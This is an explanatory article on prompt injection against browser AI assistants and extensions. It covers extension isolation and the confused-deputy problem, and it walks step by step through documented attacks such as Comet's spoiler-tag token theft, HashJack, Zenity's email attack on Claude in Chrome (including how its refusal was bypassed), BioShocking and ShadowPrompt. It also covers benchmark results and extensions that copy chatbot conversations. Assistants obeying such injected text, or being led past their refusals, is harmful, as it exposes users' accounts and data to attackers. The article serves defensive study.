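# Prompt injection across browser extensions: how instructions pass from pages and add-ons into AI assistants, and how the spread can be contained

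## How browsers keep extensions apart, and what an AI assistant changes

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a web browser, for example to block advertisements, fill in passwords or check spelling. AI companies now put assistants in the browser too. An assistant extension, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, is itself a browser extension, while a built-in assistant, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome, ships as part of the browser. Both kinds can read the page the user is viewing, and many assistants can also click, type and move between sites where the user is already logged in.

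Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the user or the developer. A browser assistant can pick up such text from a web page or from another extension in the same browser. The second route is known as cross-extension injection. In most documented cases, the text reaches only one assistant. Text that makes an assistant pass it on to others, like a computer worm, is a separate phenomenon that researchers have studied mainly in other settings.

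Browsers had mechanisms for keeping sites and extensions apart long before AI assistants arrived, and these still work as designed. An assistant can get around them without breaking any of them.

### The parts of an extension

This section describes Chrome, and other browsers differ in places. Every Chrome extension contains a file called the manifest, where the developer lists the extension's components and the permissions it needs. The central component is the service worker, a background script that runs separately from web pages and can use the browser functions those permissions allow. An extension that reads or changes web pages also has content scripts, which run on the pages themselves and do this through the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's live model of a page.

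A content script has little power beyond its page. It can call only a few browser functions directly and must message the rest of the extension for everything else, according to Google's developer guide *Content scripts*. Google's *Message passing* advises developers to trust content scripts less than the extension's service worker, because a malicious page might take over the process they run in. Developers should assume that an attacker may have written any message from a content script, and should limit the privileged actions such a message can trigger.

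Many assistants also have a side panel, which sits beside the page and can stay open while the user switches tabs. The panel is one of the extension's own pages and can use all of Chrome's extension functions, so it has about the same access as the service worker and much more than a content script.

Claude in Chrome shows how much authority an assistant needs to be useful. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists fifteen permissions, including "scripting" to read the text of pages; "debugger" to click buttons, type and take screenshots; "tabs" to open and close tabs; and "nativeMessaging" to connect the extension with Anthropic's other programs on the user's computer. According to Google's *Permissions*, the debugger permission alone produces two warnings at installation: "Access the page debugger backend" and "Read and change all your data on all websites".

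### The same-origin policy

Web pages, unlike extensions, do not get these powers. The main rule confining them is the same-origin policy, which stops documents from different origins from reading each other. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives a strict example in which a page at http://example.com cannot reach into the DOM of a page at https://example.com, because the scheme and port differ even though the host is the same. The policy is a family of rules that vary between browser functions, all meant to let users visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on other sites.

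The same-origin policy matters so much because of login sessions. When someone logs in to a mail service, the browser stores a cookie that proves the login, and it can attach that cookie to later requests even when a different site caused them. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that the reply then contains the user's private data. The policy prevents a malicious site from reading that reply, so the site can't read the user's Gmail, as it otherwise could.

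Browsers separate pages by origin, but an extension can work across origins if the user agreed to this when installing it. One extension may run content scripts on a mail site, a bank and an unknown blog, and its service worker can collect the data that all of those scripts send.

### One page, several extensions

Two extensions may run on the same page, and the browser keeps their scripts from colliding by giving each its own isolated world, a script environment with its own variables. In Google's example, a page's own script stores the greeting "hello" and an extension's content script stores "hola" under the same variable name. When the user clicks the page's button, both greetings appear in turn, because neither script has overwritten the other's variable.

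Both scripts, however, attached to the same button. Google notes that a page and its content scripts share the DOM, and that the page must use the DOM to communicate with a content script. If one extension deletes the button or rewrites a paragraph, the change applies for the page and every other extension. A paragraph carries no record of what last changed it. An extension can also run its script before any of the page's own scripts, so that its changes are in place from the start.

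An ordinary extension needs its variables isolated because foreign code might otherwise corrupt its own. An AI assistant mostly needs the page's content, which it reads from the DOM that the page and its extensions share.

The isolated world is the default, but a developer can instead run a script in the main world, the page's own script environment, where it shares variables and functions with the page's code. This is useful when an extension must intercept what a page sends. Skenderovic (2026), in *Externally connectable and sanitize senders*, a thread on the forum for Chromium extension developers, asked why messages from his main-world script reached his service worker without a sender's name. Oliver Dunk of Google's Chrome extensions team answered that the page's scripts also run in the main world, so the browser cannot tell the extension's messages from the page's. The receiving extension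 has to treat them all as untrusted.

A stranger's extension can also put a script into a site's main world, and messages from that script look like messages from the site. An extension that trusts a site's address therefore trusts every extension that can run scripts there. Some of the flaws reported in Claude in Chrome involve this kind of trust.

### Who may send a message to an extension

An extension can also receive messages directly. Chrome delivers messages from another extension's service worker or pages through a separate channel, with the sender's identifier attached, and an extension receives them only if it listens on that channel. The sample code in Google's guide compares the identifier with an approved one and ignores messages from any other sender, but this check is optional and the developer has to write it.

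The manifest setting "externally_connectable" decides who may use the channel, and its defaults are easy to get wrong. If the developer leaves the setting out, Google lets all other extensions connect but no web pages. If the developer includes it to admit a website, other extensions lose access unless the developer lists them too. So a company that lists only its own website stops other extensions from connecting directly, but any script in that website's main world can now connect, and a blocked extension may still get in through the site.

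Google's documentation is inconsistent about how broad the website list can be. The messaging guide permits a pattern that covers all addresses, but the reference page for the setting gives the same pattern as an example of an invalid one. Chrome and Safari let pages send messages to extensions this way, but according to MDN's *externally_connectable*, Firefox does not.

### What "zero permissions" means

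Reports of attacks by extensions often stress that the attacking extension had "zero permissions", which may mean only that the "permissions" list in its manifest was empty. Google's *Declare permissions* describes five separate places in the manifest where an extension can request access. These include the "permissions" list and the list of sites on which content scripts run. A content script that the developer declares in the manifest needs no further permission for the sites listed there. An extension can therefore leave its "permissions" list empty and still read and rewrite every page on those sites. It can do so in the main world too, because the same declaration sets the world in which the script runs.

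The user can see all of this, because Google counts the sites for content scripts among the entries that can trigger a warning. *Extension Permissions*, a document on the inner workings of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, confirms that the browser treats these sites the same as sites in the ordinary permission lists when it generates warnings. Google's older page *Declare permissions and warn users* gives the wording as "Read and change your data on", followed by the name of the site. For an extension that runs everywhere, the warning covers all the user's data on the websites they visit. "Zero permissions" is therefore a misleading description of what the user agreed to, although it accurately describes one list in the manifest.

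The warning gives limited protection. Its wording is the same for a translation tool and a hostile extension that run on the same site. An extension with access to all sites can reach a chatbot's site, but the warning doesn't mention the chatbot. The protection is even weaker for updates, because Chrome compares the warnings that the old and new versions would produce and disables the extension only if the new version would produce one the user has not accepted. An extension that already has access to all sites can therefore add a script for an assistant's website in an update, and the user will not see a new warning.

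Chrome displays no warnings when a developer loads an extension from a folder, so a researcher's demonstration recorded this way cannot show what someone installing the extension from the Chrome Web Store would have seen.

The permissions "activeTab" and "scripting" display no warning, and together they let an extension run a script in the current tab. The user has to invoke the extension first, and the access ends when the tab closes or moves to another page.

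The warning has a more basic limit once an assistant is present, because it describes only what the new extension can do by itself. A user who accepts "Read and change your data on" one site has considered the risk to that site, but not what the extension might get an assistant to do on all the others.

### Instructions, data and confused deputies

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its authority for a caller who lacks that authority. The program need not contain malicious code. The usual fix is to make the program check who it is acting for.

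Language models make the check hard. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written program executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never executes the data as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the text of documents as one sequence and predicts what comes next, without any such separation.

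David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may obey. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system writes text that the system will later read. David C concludes that models are "inherently confusable" deputies, that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully cure the problem, and that designers should limit the damage instead. His view of the future is a cautious forecast, but his description of present models is harder to dispute. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) also put prompt injection in the same class as confused-deputy attacks.

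### What changes when the deputy sits in the browser

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes three forms in which a browser assistant can receive a page: text taken from the DOM, screenshots, and the accessibility tree, a compact description of headings, fields and buttons that browsers maintain for screen readers. A form field that takes more than a hundred lines of page code can take only a few in the accessibility tree. The model outputs a structured command, such as typing certain words into field 39. The extension carries out the command and captures the page again, and the cycle repeats.

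All these views go into one context, the running text from which the model works, along with the user's request. The context therefore holds both the page from the first site and the page from the second. This does not break the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site reading another, because an extension read both pages with the user's permission. But a sentence from the first site is now next to private data from the second, and the model can act on either with the user's logins. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, considers general-purpose autonomous browsing unsafe for this reason and argues for specialised tools with limits set in ordinary code. He has a commercial interest in this argument because his own product is such a tool, but the mechanism he describes does not depend on that product.

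The assistant also undermines the old assumption that extensions don't need to defend themselves against each other. In the forum thread, Skenderovic said his company does not defend its product against other extensions, because a malicious extension can do whatever it wants in its own isolated world and has no need to tamper with theirs. That reasoning is sensible for most extensions, but it holds only when the victim can do nothing the attacker can't. An assistant with debugger access to every site can do far more than a content script on one site, which gives a malicious extension a reason to tamper with it.

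An extension with access to all sites could read the user's mail without an assistant's help, but it still gains something from an assistant that is connected to other accounts or to programs on the computer. The extension with the least access gains the most, which is why the meaning of "zero permissions" matters.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user reading an article types "summarise this page and email it to me" into the assistant's side panel. The request is harmless and, as far as the user knows, so is the page. The steps below use features that Anthropic documents for Claude in Chrome, and assume a generic design where internal details could vary.

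1. The panel hands the request to the extension's service worker. Typing is not the only way to start a task. Anthropic also lets users run saved prompts on a schedule and start browser work from its desktop programs. If an assistant extension accepts tasks from a website or from other extensions, an outside message can enter here and pass for the user's own request.

2. The extension reads the article. Outside text enters with it: the author's words, but also readers' comments, advertisements, and anything that another extension has written into the DOM. Some of it may be invisible to the user, such as white letters on a white background.

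3. The text travels from the page to the service worker. If it goes by way of a content script, this is the crossing at which Google tells developers to expect forged messages. A forgery here could replace the article altogether, or ask for some action other than the one the user wanted.

4. The extension assembles the context and sends it to the model. Besides the request and the article, the context may hold earlier parts of the conversation and pages from other tabs that the user has placed in the assistant's tab group. Text that entered an hour ago from a different site can take effect now.

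5. The model writes the summary and turns to the email. It may open the user's webmail in a tab, where the user is already logged in. The inbox is full of text by other people, since anyone who knows the address can put a subject line there, and other extensions may run scripts on the mail site. The assistant may instead use a connector, a direct link to the mail service. That bypasses the DOM and the other extensions, but any message it fetches still comes from whoever wrote it.

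6. Before sending, the assistant may reach an approval step, a request to the user to confirm the action. Claude's side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews each action for safety and pauses only when it judges that the user must decide. Where the confirmation appears also matters. A button in the page's DOM is within reach of every content script on that page, and another extension could press it. A button in the side panel is out of their reach, because the panel is not a web page.

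7. The extension fills in the message and clicks "send". The mail service receives the request inside the user's own session. If injected text changed the recipient at some earlier step, the summary, or whatever else the model has added to it, now leaves from the user's account. In the newer version of the panel the conversation is also saved and can be resumed on another device, with the injected text still in it.

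The outside messages in steps 1 and 3 and the stray click in step 6 are familiar problems. A developer can refuse unknown senders, accept fewer kinds of command, and keep the approval button out of the page. Checking the sender does not help with the text that comes in at steps 2 and 5, because the sender is the page the user asked about. An assistant that refused to read text written by strangers could not summarise the article.

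## How a web page gets instructions into an assistant extension

A web page can get instructions into an assistant in two ways. It can contain hostile text, which the assistant reads because the user asked for help with that page. Or a script on the page can send the extension a message that the extension accepts as the user's request. A forged request depends on a fault in the extension's code, which a developer can repair.

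Most published attacks that use hostile text target assistants built into the browser. They are also relevant to assistant extensions, because extensions put page content into the model's context in the same way. One of the most damaging demonstrations was against an extension, Claude in Chrome.

### Hidden text on a page

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a July 2025 attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, made by the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant.

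In the demonstration, the attacker needed only a Reddit account to post a comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the discussion, clicked Comet's button for summarising the page, and did nothing more. Comet read the covered text along with the rest. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then used the email address to start a new login at a variant of Perplexity's web address where the user was not already logged in, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time password. Comet opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, read the password, and posted it with the email address as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

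Every site in this chain correctly served a logged-in user, and the same-origin policy had nothing to block. Chaikin and Sahib trace the flaw to Comet passing part of the page to its model without distinguishing that part from the user's request.

Perplexity acknowledged the report after two days and released a fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, and Brave published its findings a week later. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported the problem again.

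### Instructions in the address

Hostile text can be in the web address instead of on the page. An address can end in a fragment, the part after the "#" sign, which the browser normally uses to jump to a place on the page and never sends to the website. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, found that several built-in assistants received the whole address, including the fragment, as part of their context. An attacker could therefore take the address of a bank's real website, add instructions after the "#", and send the link to a victim. Simonovich, who works for the network security firm Cato Networks, named the technique HashJack.

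The victim opens the link and asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what new services the bank offers. The page is genuine, and the bank's server logs contain no trace of the instructions. In tests on demonstration sites, Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome all included the attacker's text in their answers, including fake support numbers, invented news about a share price and altered medicine doses. Comet also acted on its own, sending personal details and transactions from the page to an address the attacker controlled when the user asked about eligibility for a loan. Simonovich did not observe this in Copilot or Gemini. Edge asked for confirmation before opening an inserted link, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches.

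The three companies reacted differently:

- Microsoft confirmed the issue in September 2025 and reported a fix on 27 October.
- Perplexity's bug-reporting service first closed the report because it saw no security impact. Perplexity later rated the flaw critical and applied its final fix on 18 November.
- Google reproduced the behaviour within two days of the report but gave it a low severity, and in October marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Gemini still behaved this way when Simonovich published on 25 November.

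Google's answer is easier to understand given that Gemini only produced misleading text in these tests, although a wrong dose next to a real pharmacy page could hurt someone. HashJack also requires the victim to arrive through the attacker's link, which qualifies the claim that it can turn any legitimate website into a weapon.

HashJack did not work on Claude for Chrome or on Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and Simonovich does not explain why. Those assistants may have left the URL fragment out of the model's context, or they may have included it without the model following its instructions. Only leaving the fragment out would be a dependable protection.

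### Emails, invitations and comments

In August 2026 Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on five browser assistants at the Black Hat security conference. Zenity calls the underlying technique Intent Collision. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the assistant treats instructions in the content it reads as part of the user's request, and carries out the combined request using the user's accounts. An attacker who can guess what people commonly ask for can write text that looks like the next step of the task.

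Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's extension. The researchers sent the victim a friendly email from "John" suggesting coffee. The email also contained hidden text, passages made to look like turns of the conversation between user and assistant, and an image containing instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, Claude read the message and followed its instructions to run a script with a tool that executes code inside the open page.

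At first, Claude refused scripts that openly tried to read page data or contact other servers. The researchers got around this by hiding the harmful code in an outside software package, so that the script Claude saw appeared only to generate an identification number. Claude then delivered the summary as requested, while the hidden code copied the inbox to the researchers' server. In further demonstrations, they shared all the files in the victim's Google Drive with themselves and took over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts, using the login or reset codes that each service emails to the victim's inbox.

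Press reports said these attacks needed no clicks. That is accurate for the inbox, because the script tool ran without asking the user to approve the site, even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. For Google Drive in that mode, the injected text made Claude add Drive to its proposed plan, which described the attack as ordinary help with email and files. The attack continued after the user approved the plan.

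Zenity reported the attack to Anthropic on 27 December 2025. A month later the report was closed as "informative", a label for findings that do not need an immediate fix. A second report in January was closed as a duplicate, and Anthropic declared it ineligible for its disclosure programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the problem was still unpatched in August 2026.

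A calendar invitation served the same purpose in an attack on Comet that Zenity (2026) first disclosed on 3 March. The user asked the assistant to accept what looked like a real meeting. Hidden instructions in the invitation sent Comet to the attacker's website, which contained a longer set of instructions. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that Comet then read files on the user's computer and sent their contents out in an ordinary page request. It could also operate 1Password, a separate password manager extension that the user had left unlocked, and hand over all the stored passwords. Perplexity responded by blocking the assistant's access to local file addresses. Zenity got past the block twice by writing the addresses in forms that the filter did not recognise.

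On Atlas, the attack began with a comment on X. The user asked the assistant to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, and the comment led Atlas to a page with further instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser, read the contact list and sent phishing messages to everyone on it. In a second scenario, it filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address. OpenAI's restrictions prevented it from pressing the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. OpenAI acknowledged the report in January 2026 but, as SecurityWeek notes, had no easy patch because the attack uses the product's main function of reading one site and acting on another. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI was permanently closing Atlas on 9 August.

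Zenity also attacked assistants through the browsing history. A single click by the user or the assistant planted fake entries there, which assistants with access to the history later treated as facts about the user. On Gemini, the attack deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. The entries remain until the user clears the history, so they may take effect long after the page that planted them is gone.

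These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do. In the talk *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) calls Intent Collision a universal technique, but results from five products are not enough to support that claim.

### A game that rewards wrong answers

When a user asks the assistant to follow a page's instructions, it cannot ignore them all. LayerX, a browser security firm, built a puzzle page around this situation and named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is conditioned to obey a phrase. *BioShocking AI* (Underhill, 2026) reported the attack on 29 June.

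The user asks the assistant to solve the puzzle, which is to add two and two. The page rejects four and accepts five. Once the assistant has learned that wrong answers win, the page displays an instruction to open another address and copy the contents. That address redirects to a code repository belonging to the user's employer, where LayerX had placed a file with login details for the test. The assistant wins the game by copying the login details into it.

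LayerX reports that its attack worked on all six products it tried: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the lesser-known browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. It lists OpenAI's product as fixed and Anthropic's as "Patch failed". Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the three smaller companies did not reply.

LayerX says the false arithmetic leads the model to act as if it has left the real world, where its safety rules apply. This is plausible, but the test does not establish it. LayerX describes no comparison with a page that used correct arithmetic, which might have worked just as well because the redirect alone conceals where the assistant is going. The test shows more clearly that nothing stopped the assistant from copying data out of an account unrelated to the game it was playing.

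### ShadowPrompt: a message accepted as the user's request

All these attacks depended on the assistant misjudging something it read. ShadowPrompt, a flaw that the extension security firm Koi found in Claude in Chrome, required no such mistake, because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's prompts.

Anthropic's extension accepted messages from the company's website. One type of message, intended for the new-user demonstration, carried a free-text prompt, which the extension passed to Claude to execute. A wildcard rule let any subdomain of claude.ai send this message. The rule treated claude.ai and a-cdn.claude.ai as the same trusted sender, although they are different origins to the browser.

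The subdomain a-cdn.claude.ai hosted a CAPTCHA that Arkose Labs supplied to Anthropic, a test that distinguishes people from automated visitors. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, noticed a version number in the component's address, looked for earlier versions, and found an old one still online. This old version accepted messages without checking which website sent them, and it inserted their text into its page as HTML, the code of web pages, so the text could include a working script. This kind of flaw, called cross-site scripting, lets an attacker's script run with the identity of somebody else's site.

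The complete attack ran as follows:

1. The user visits a page that the attacker controls. The user does not have to open Claude or click anything.
2. The page loads the old CAPTCHA component in an invisible frame, a small page embedded within the larger one.
3. The attacker's page sends the frame a message containing a script. The component inserts it, and the script now runs as part of a-cdn.claude.ai.
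4. The script sends the extension a message of the type meant for new users, with a prompt of the attacker's choice.
5. The extension checks the sender's address, finds that it matches the wildcard rule, and places the prompt in Claude's side panel as a request from the user.
6. Claude carries out the request with the user's logins.

Koi's demonstration ended with the theft of a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi sells software that monitors companies' browser extensions, so it has a commercial interest in alarming examples, but Anthropic confirmed this flaw.

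Koi reported ShadowPrompt on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a repaired extension that accepts such messages only from the exact address https://claude.ai, and Koi confirmed three days later that the attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it on 29 January, because users with older versions remained exposed as long as the CAPTCHA component was online. Koi informed Arkose Labs on 3 February. Arkose confirmed the flaw within a day and fixed it on 19 February. Koi ran a final test on 24 February and found everything resolved. The Hacker News identifies the repaired extension as version 1.0.41, and Koi advises users to have that version or later.

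Requiring an exact match with claude.ai removes every subdomain from the trusted set. It still allows any script that runs on claude.ai itself, including one injected by another extension, as in the later ClaudeBleed flaw.

A vendor can treat forged requests and hostile text differently, as Anthropic did with the two reports it received one day apart in December. Both described how an outsider could gain control of a user's accounts through Claude in Chrome. Koi's report, on forged requests, identified a rule that an engineer could tighten, and a fix followed within three weeks. Zenity's report concerned hostile text reaching an assistant that reads email and can run scripts, and Anthropic closed it as informational.

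### What training the model can do

Developers mark the parts of an assistant's context to show the model which text came from the user and which came from a tool, such as the text of a web page. Training can teach the model to treat commands in a tool's results as content and not obey them. But the marks are themselves text in the same sequence, so the model can still mistake a tool's text for the user's. Zenity's email tried to cause this mistake by including imitation conversation turns. Better training makes such mistakes less frequent.

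Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the test report released with the model) defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results. Anthropic's detectors for injected text also inspect tool results. A ShadowPrompt message doesn't arrive in a tool result, so the definition doesn't cover it and the detectors don't inspect it. The extension marked the attacker's prompt as the user's before the model received it, so a model that faithfully follows its user will follow that prompt too.

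The main defence left from training is then the model's general refusal of harmful requests, which Anthropic measures separately. In a set of 112 tasks in which it controlled a computer, Opus 5, tested without extra safeguards, refused 93.75% of harmful requests, such as those to surveil private individuals or distribute harmful content. But an attacker who forges a user's request can ask for something much more ordinary, such as sharing a folder. The user is entitled to request this, and the action is the same whether the recipient is a colleague or a thief.

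A model can also become better at resisting injection while becoming less likely to refuse malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test. In the coding and computer-use tests, however, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic also cautions that in at least some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

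### How often injection succeeds

Anthropic announced its Chrome extension as an invitation-only preview on 26 August 2025, and much of the announcement concerned prompt injection. Two days earlier, the software developer Simon Willison had predicted that the whole idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely" (Willison, 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*). Anthropic has since replaced the figures from that period more than once.

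In November 2025 Anthropic tested models against an attacker that refined its approach as it went and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that comparison, 8.0% of attacks succeeded when the model had no other protection. The safeguards then in use lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

The July 2026 system card uses a new and apparently harder test, so its figures are not directly comparable with the November series. Anthropic chose 129 browser environments containing attacks by professional testers, made sure the assistant would encounter each attack in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and allowed ten attempts per environment. A program checked whether each attack succeeded. The table gives the results for models using extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting.

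| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

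Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines the detectors for injected text with a classifier that can block the assistant's actions. The column without safeguards measures the effect of training alone, which varies a great deal between models. About 30% of attempts succeeded against two models released by the same company, compared with fewer than 1% against Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Against Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with extended thinking and 17.8% without it.

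The successes were also concentrated. Opus 5's 3.70% corresponds to about 48 of 1,290 attempts, all in 11 environments, so an attack that worked at all worked in roughly four attempts out of ten. The average over all environments therefore understates the risk to someone whose assistant encounters such an attack.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which none of 1,290 attempts succeeded. That result holds only with auto mode switched on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23% at the usual 95% confidence level (3 divided by 1,290). But ten attempts in one environment are hardly independent, and counting the 129 environments instead raises the limit to about 2.3%. Even this assumes that the environments, which Anthropic selected, are a fair sample of what attackers will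 try. Anthropic also ran the test in Claude Cowork, another of its products that can use the browser, rather than in the Chrome extension. The test did not include forged requests.

A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan allows a comparison with other companies' models, although it covers coding, tool use and computer control and is not specific to browsers. Gray Swan developed it with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, starting from attacks that people had devised in a competition. The set used here contains 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, in 28 scenarios. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

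- Claude Opus 5: 2.0%, and 0.2% on a single attempt
- Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5%
- Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company: 16.5%
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0%, and 3.1% on a single attempt

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so the comparison did not obviously favour Claude. Cheaper models in a family can be less resistant to prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in controlling a computer through the screen.

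### Injections on the live web

Skilled people design laboratory attacks to succeed. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, instead looked for instructions that website owners and visitors have actually put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a program to find 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the subject.

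Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections in the archive, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. More examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. They call injections widespread, which seems a strong word for eight pages in a million, but their method probably undercounts. It misses any injection that avoids the typical phrases, and a carefully written one, such as an email that reads like the next step of a task, doesn't need them. It also misses injections in private mailboxes and calendars, which a public archive doesn't include.

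Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections found in the archive, and people who supplied content such as job advertisements were responsible for another 17.6%. Comments and other contributions by visitors, the route Brave used in its attack on Comet, accounted for 220 injections, or 1.8%.

The aims are mostly modest too. In the full collection, about 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 are meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by making them produce a telltale reply. Around 1,500 promote or damage a reputation, and one common template is an instruction to treat its page as the authoritative source on a topic. Many others are meant only to disrupt. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Most injections are copied, with 54 templates covering 95% of the cases.

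About 70% of the injections are in places that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends before the page. Injections in headers can reach crawlers that process the server's whole reply, but an assistant that works from screenshots or from the DOM would not normally receive them.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing them, across 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which shows when a sentence comes from a comment or a hidden element, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

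## How a hostile extension reads and rewrites chatbot conversations

An extension that runs scripts on a chatbot's website has access to every conversation the user has there, whereas hostile text on a web page affects an assistant only if the assistant opens that page. The extension can copy what the user and the chatbot write, or type its own question and collect the answer. Several extension publishers have copied conversations on a large scale, but the evidence for extensions typing their own questions comes mostly from researchers' demonstrations.

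### How an extension becomes hostile

Some extensions are malware from the day they enter the store. To disguise one, the publisher usually copies a popular tool, so that users get what they expected, and adds code that collects their data.

Others start out harmless and become hostile through an update. Chrome and Edge install updates automatically, so a publisher with millions of users can send new code to all of them at once. According to LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026), 4.33% of the extensions in its customers' browsers changed their permissions within a year, compared with 25% of AI extensions. Most of these changes may be innocent, since new features often need new permissions. But the figures leave out updates that changed how an extension uses the permissions it already had.

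A new owner can make the same kind of change, because whoever buys an extension also gets its users and the ability to send them updates. LayerX warns that extensions "change hands" but names no case. Its earlier *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2025* estimated that a quarter of the extensions in Chrome's store had gone a year without an update and came from publishers identified only by a Gmail address. LayerX considers these possibly abandoned and open to takeover. This is a reason to worry about sales, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

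Some publishers can change what an extension does without updating it. Zargarov's *When Productivity Extensions Become Attack Platforms* describes 32 extensions disguised as text counters, note-taking tools and the like, with more than 6,150 users in total. They fetched configuration files from the operators' server that determined which websites would trigger extra actions, so the operators could change the extensions' behaviour after the stores had reviewed them. The extensions mostly collected browsing data and redirected shoppers through links that earned the operators a commission.

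Hostile code can also lie dormant. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million installations, after the security firm Stripe OLT found that the official version contained hidden code for collecting browsing history. The code was inactive, and ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports no evidence that any data had left users' browsers.

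### Urban VPN

Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool for private browsing, had six million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Edge. On 9 July 2025 its publisher released version 5.5.0, which copied users' conversations with chatbots. Koi, the firm that found ShadowPrompt, discovered the copying while searching for extensions that could read AI conversations and send them elsewhere. It published its analysis in December.

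The copying worked in four steps:

1. The extension watched the user's tabs. When one of them opened a targeted chatbot, it put a script written for that chatbot into the page.
2. The script replaced fetch() and XMLHttpRequest, the two browser functions that the page used to exchange data with its server. All requests and replies now passed through the extension's code, before the browser had displayed the reply.
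3. The script picked out the prompts, answers, times and conversation identifiers, and posted them to the extension's content script.
4. The content script handed them to the service worker, which compressed them and sent them to Urban VPN's servers.

The script in step 2 had to run in the main world to replace the page's own functions. Koi counts ten targeted platforms but names eight: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. The script kept copying conversations when the VPN was disconnected, and users had no setting to stop the copying. The extension had an "AI protection" feature that warned users who were about to give a chatbot personal data, but Urban VPN received the conversation whether this feature was on or off.

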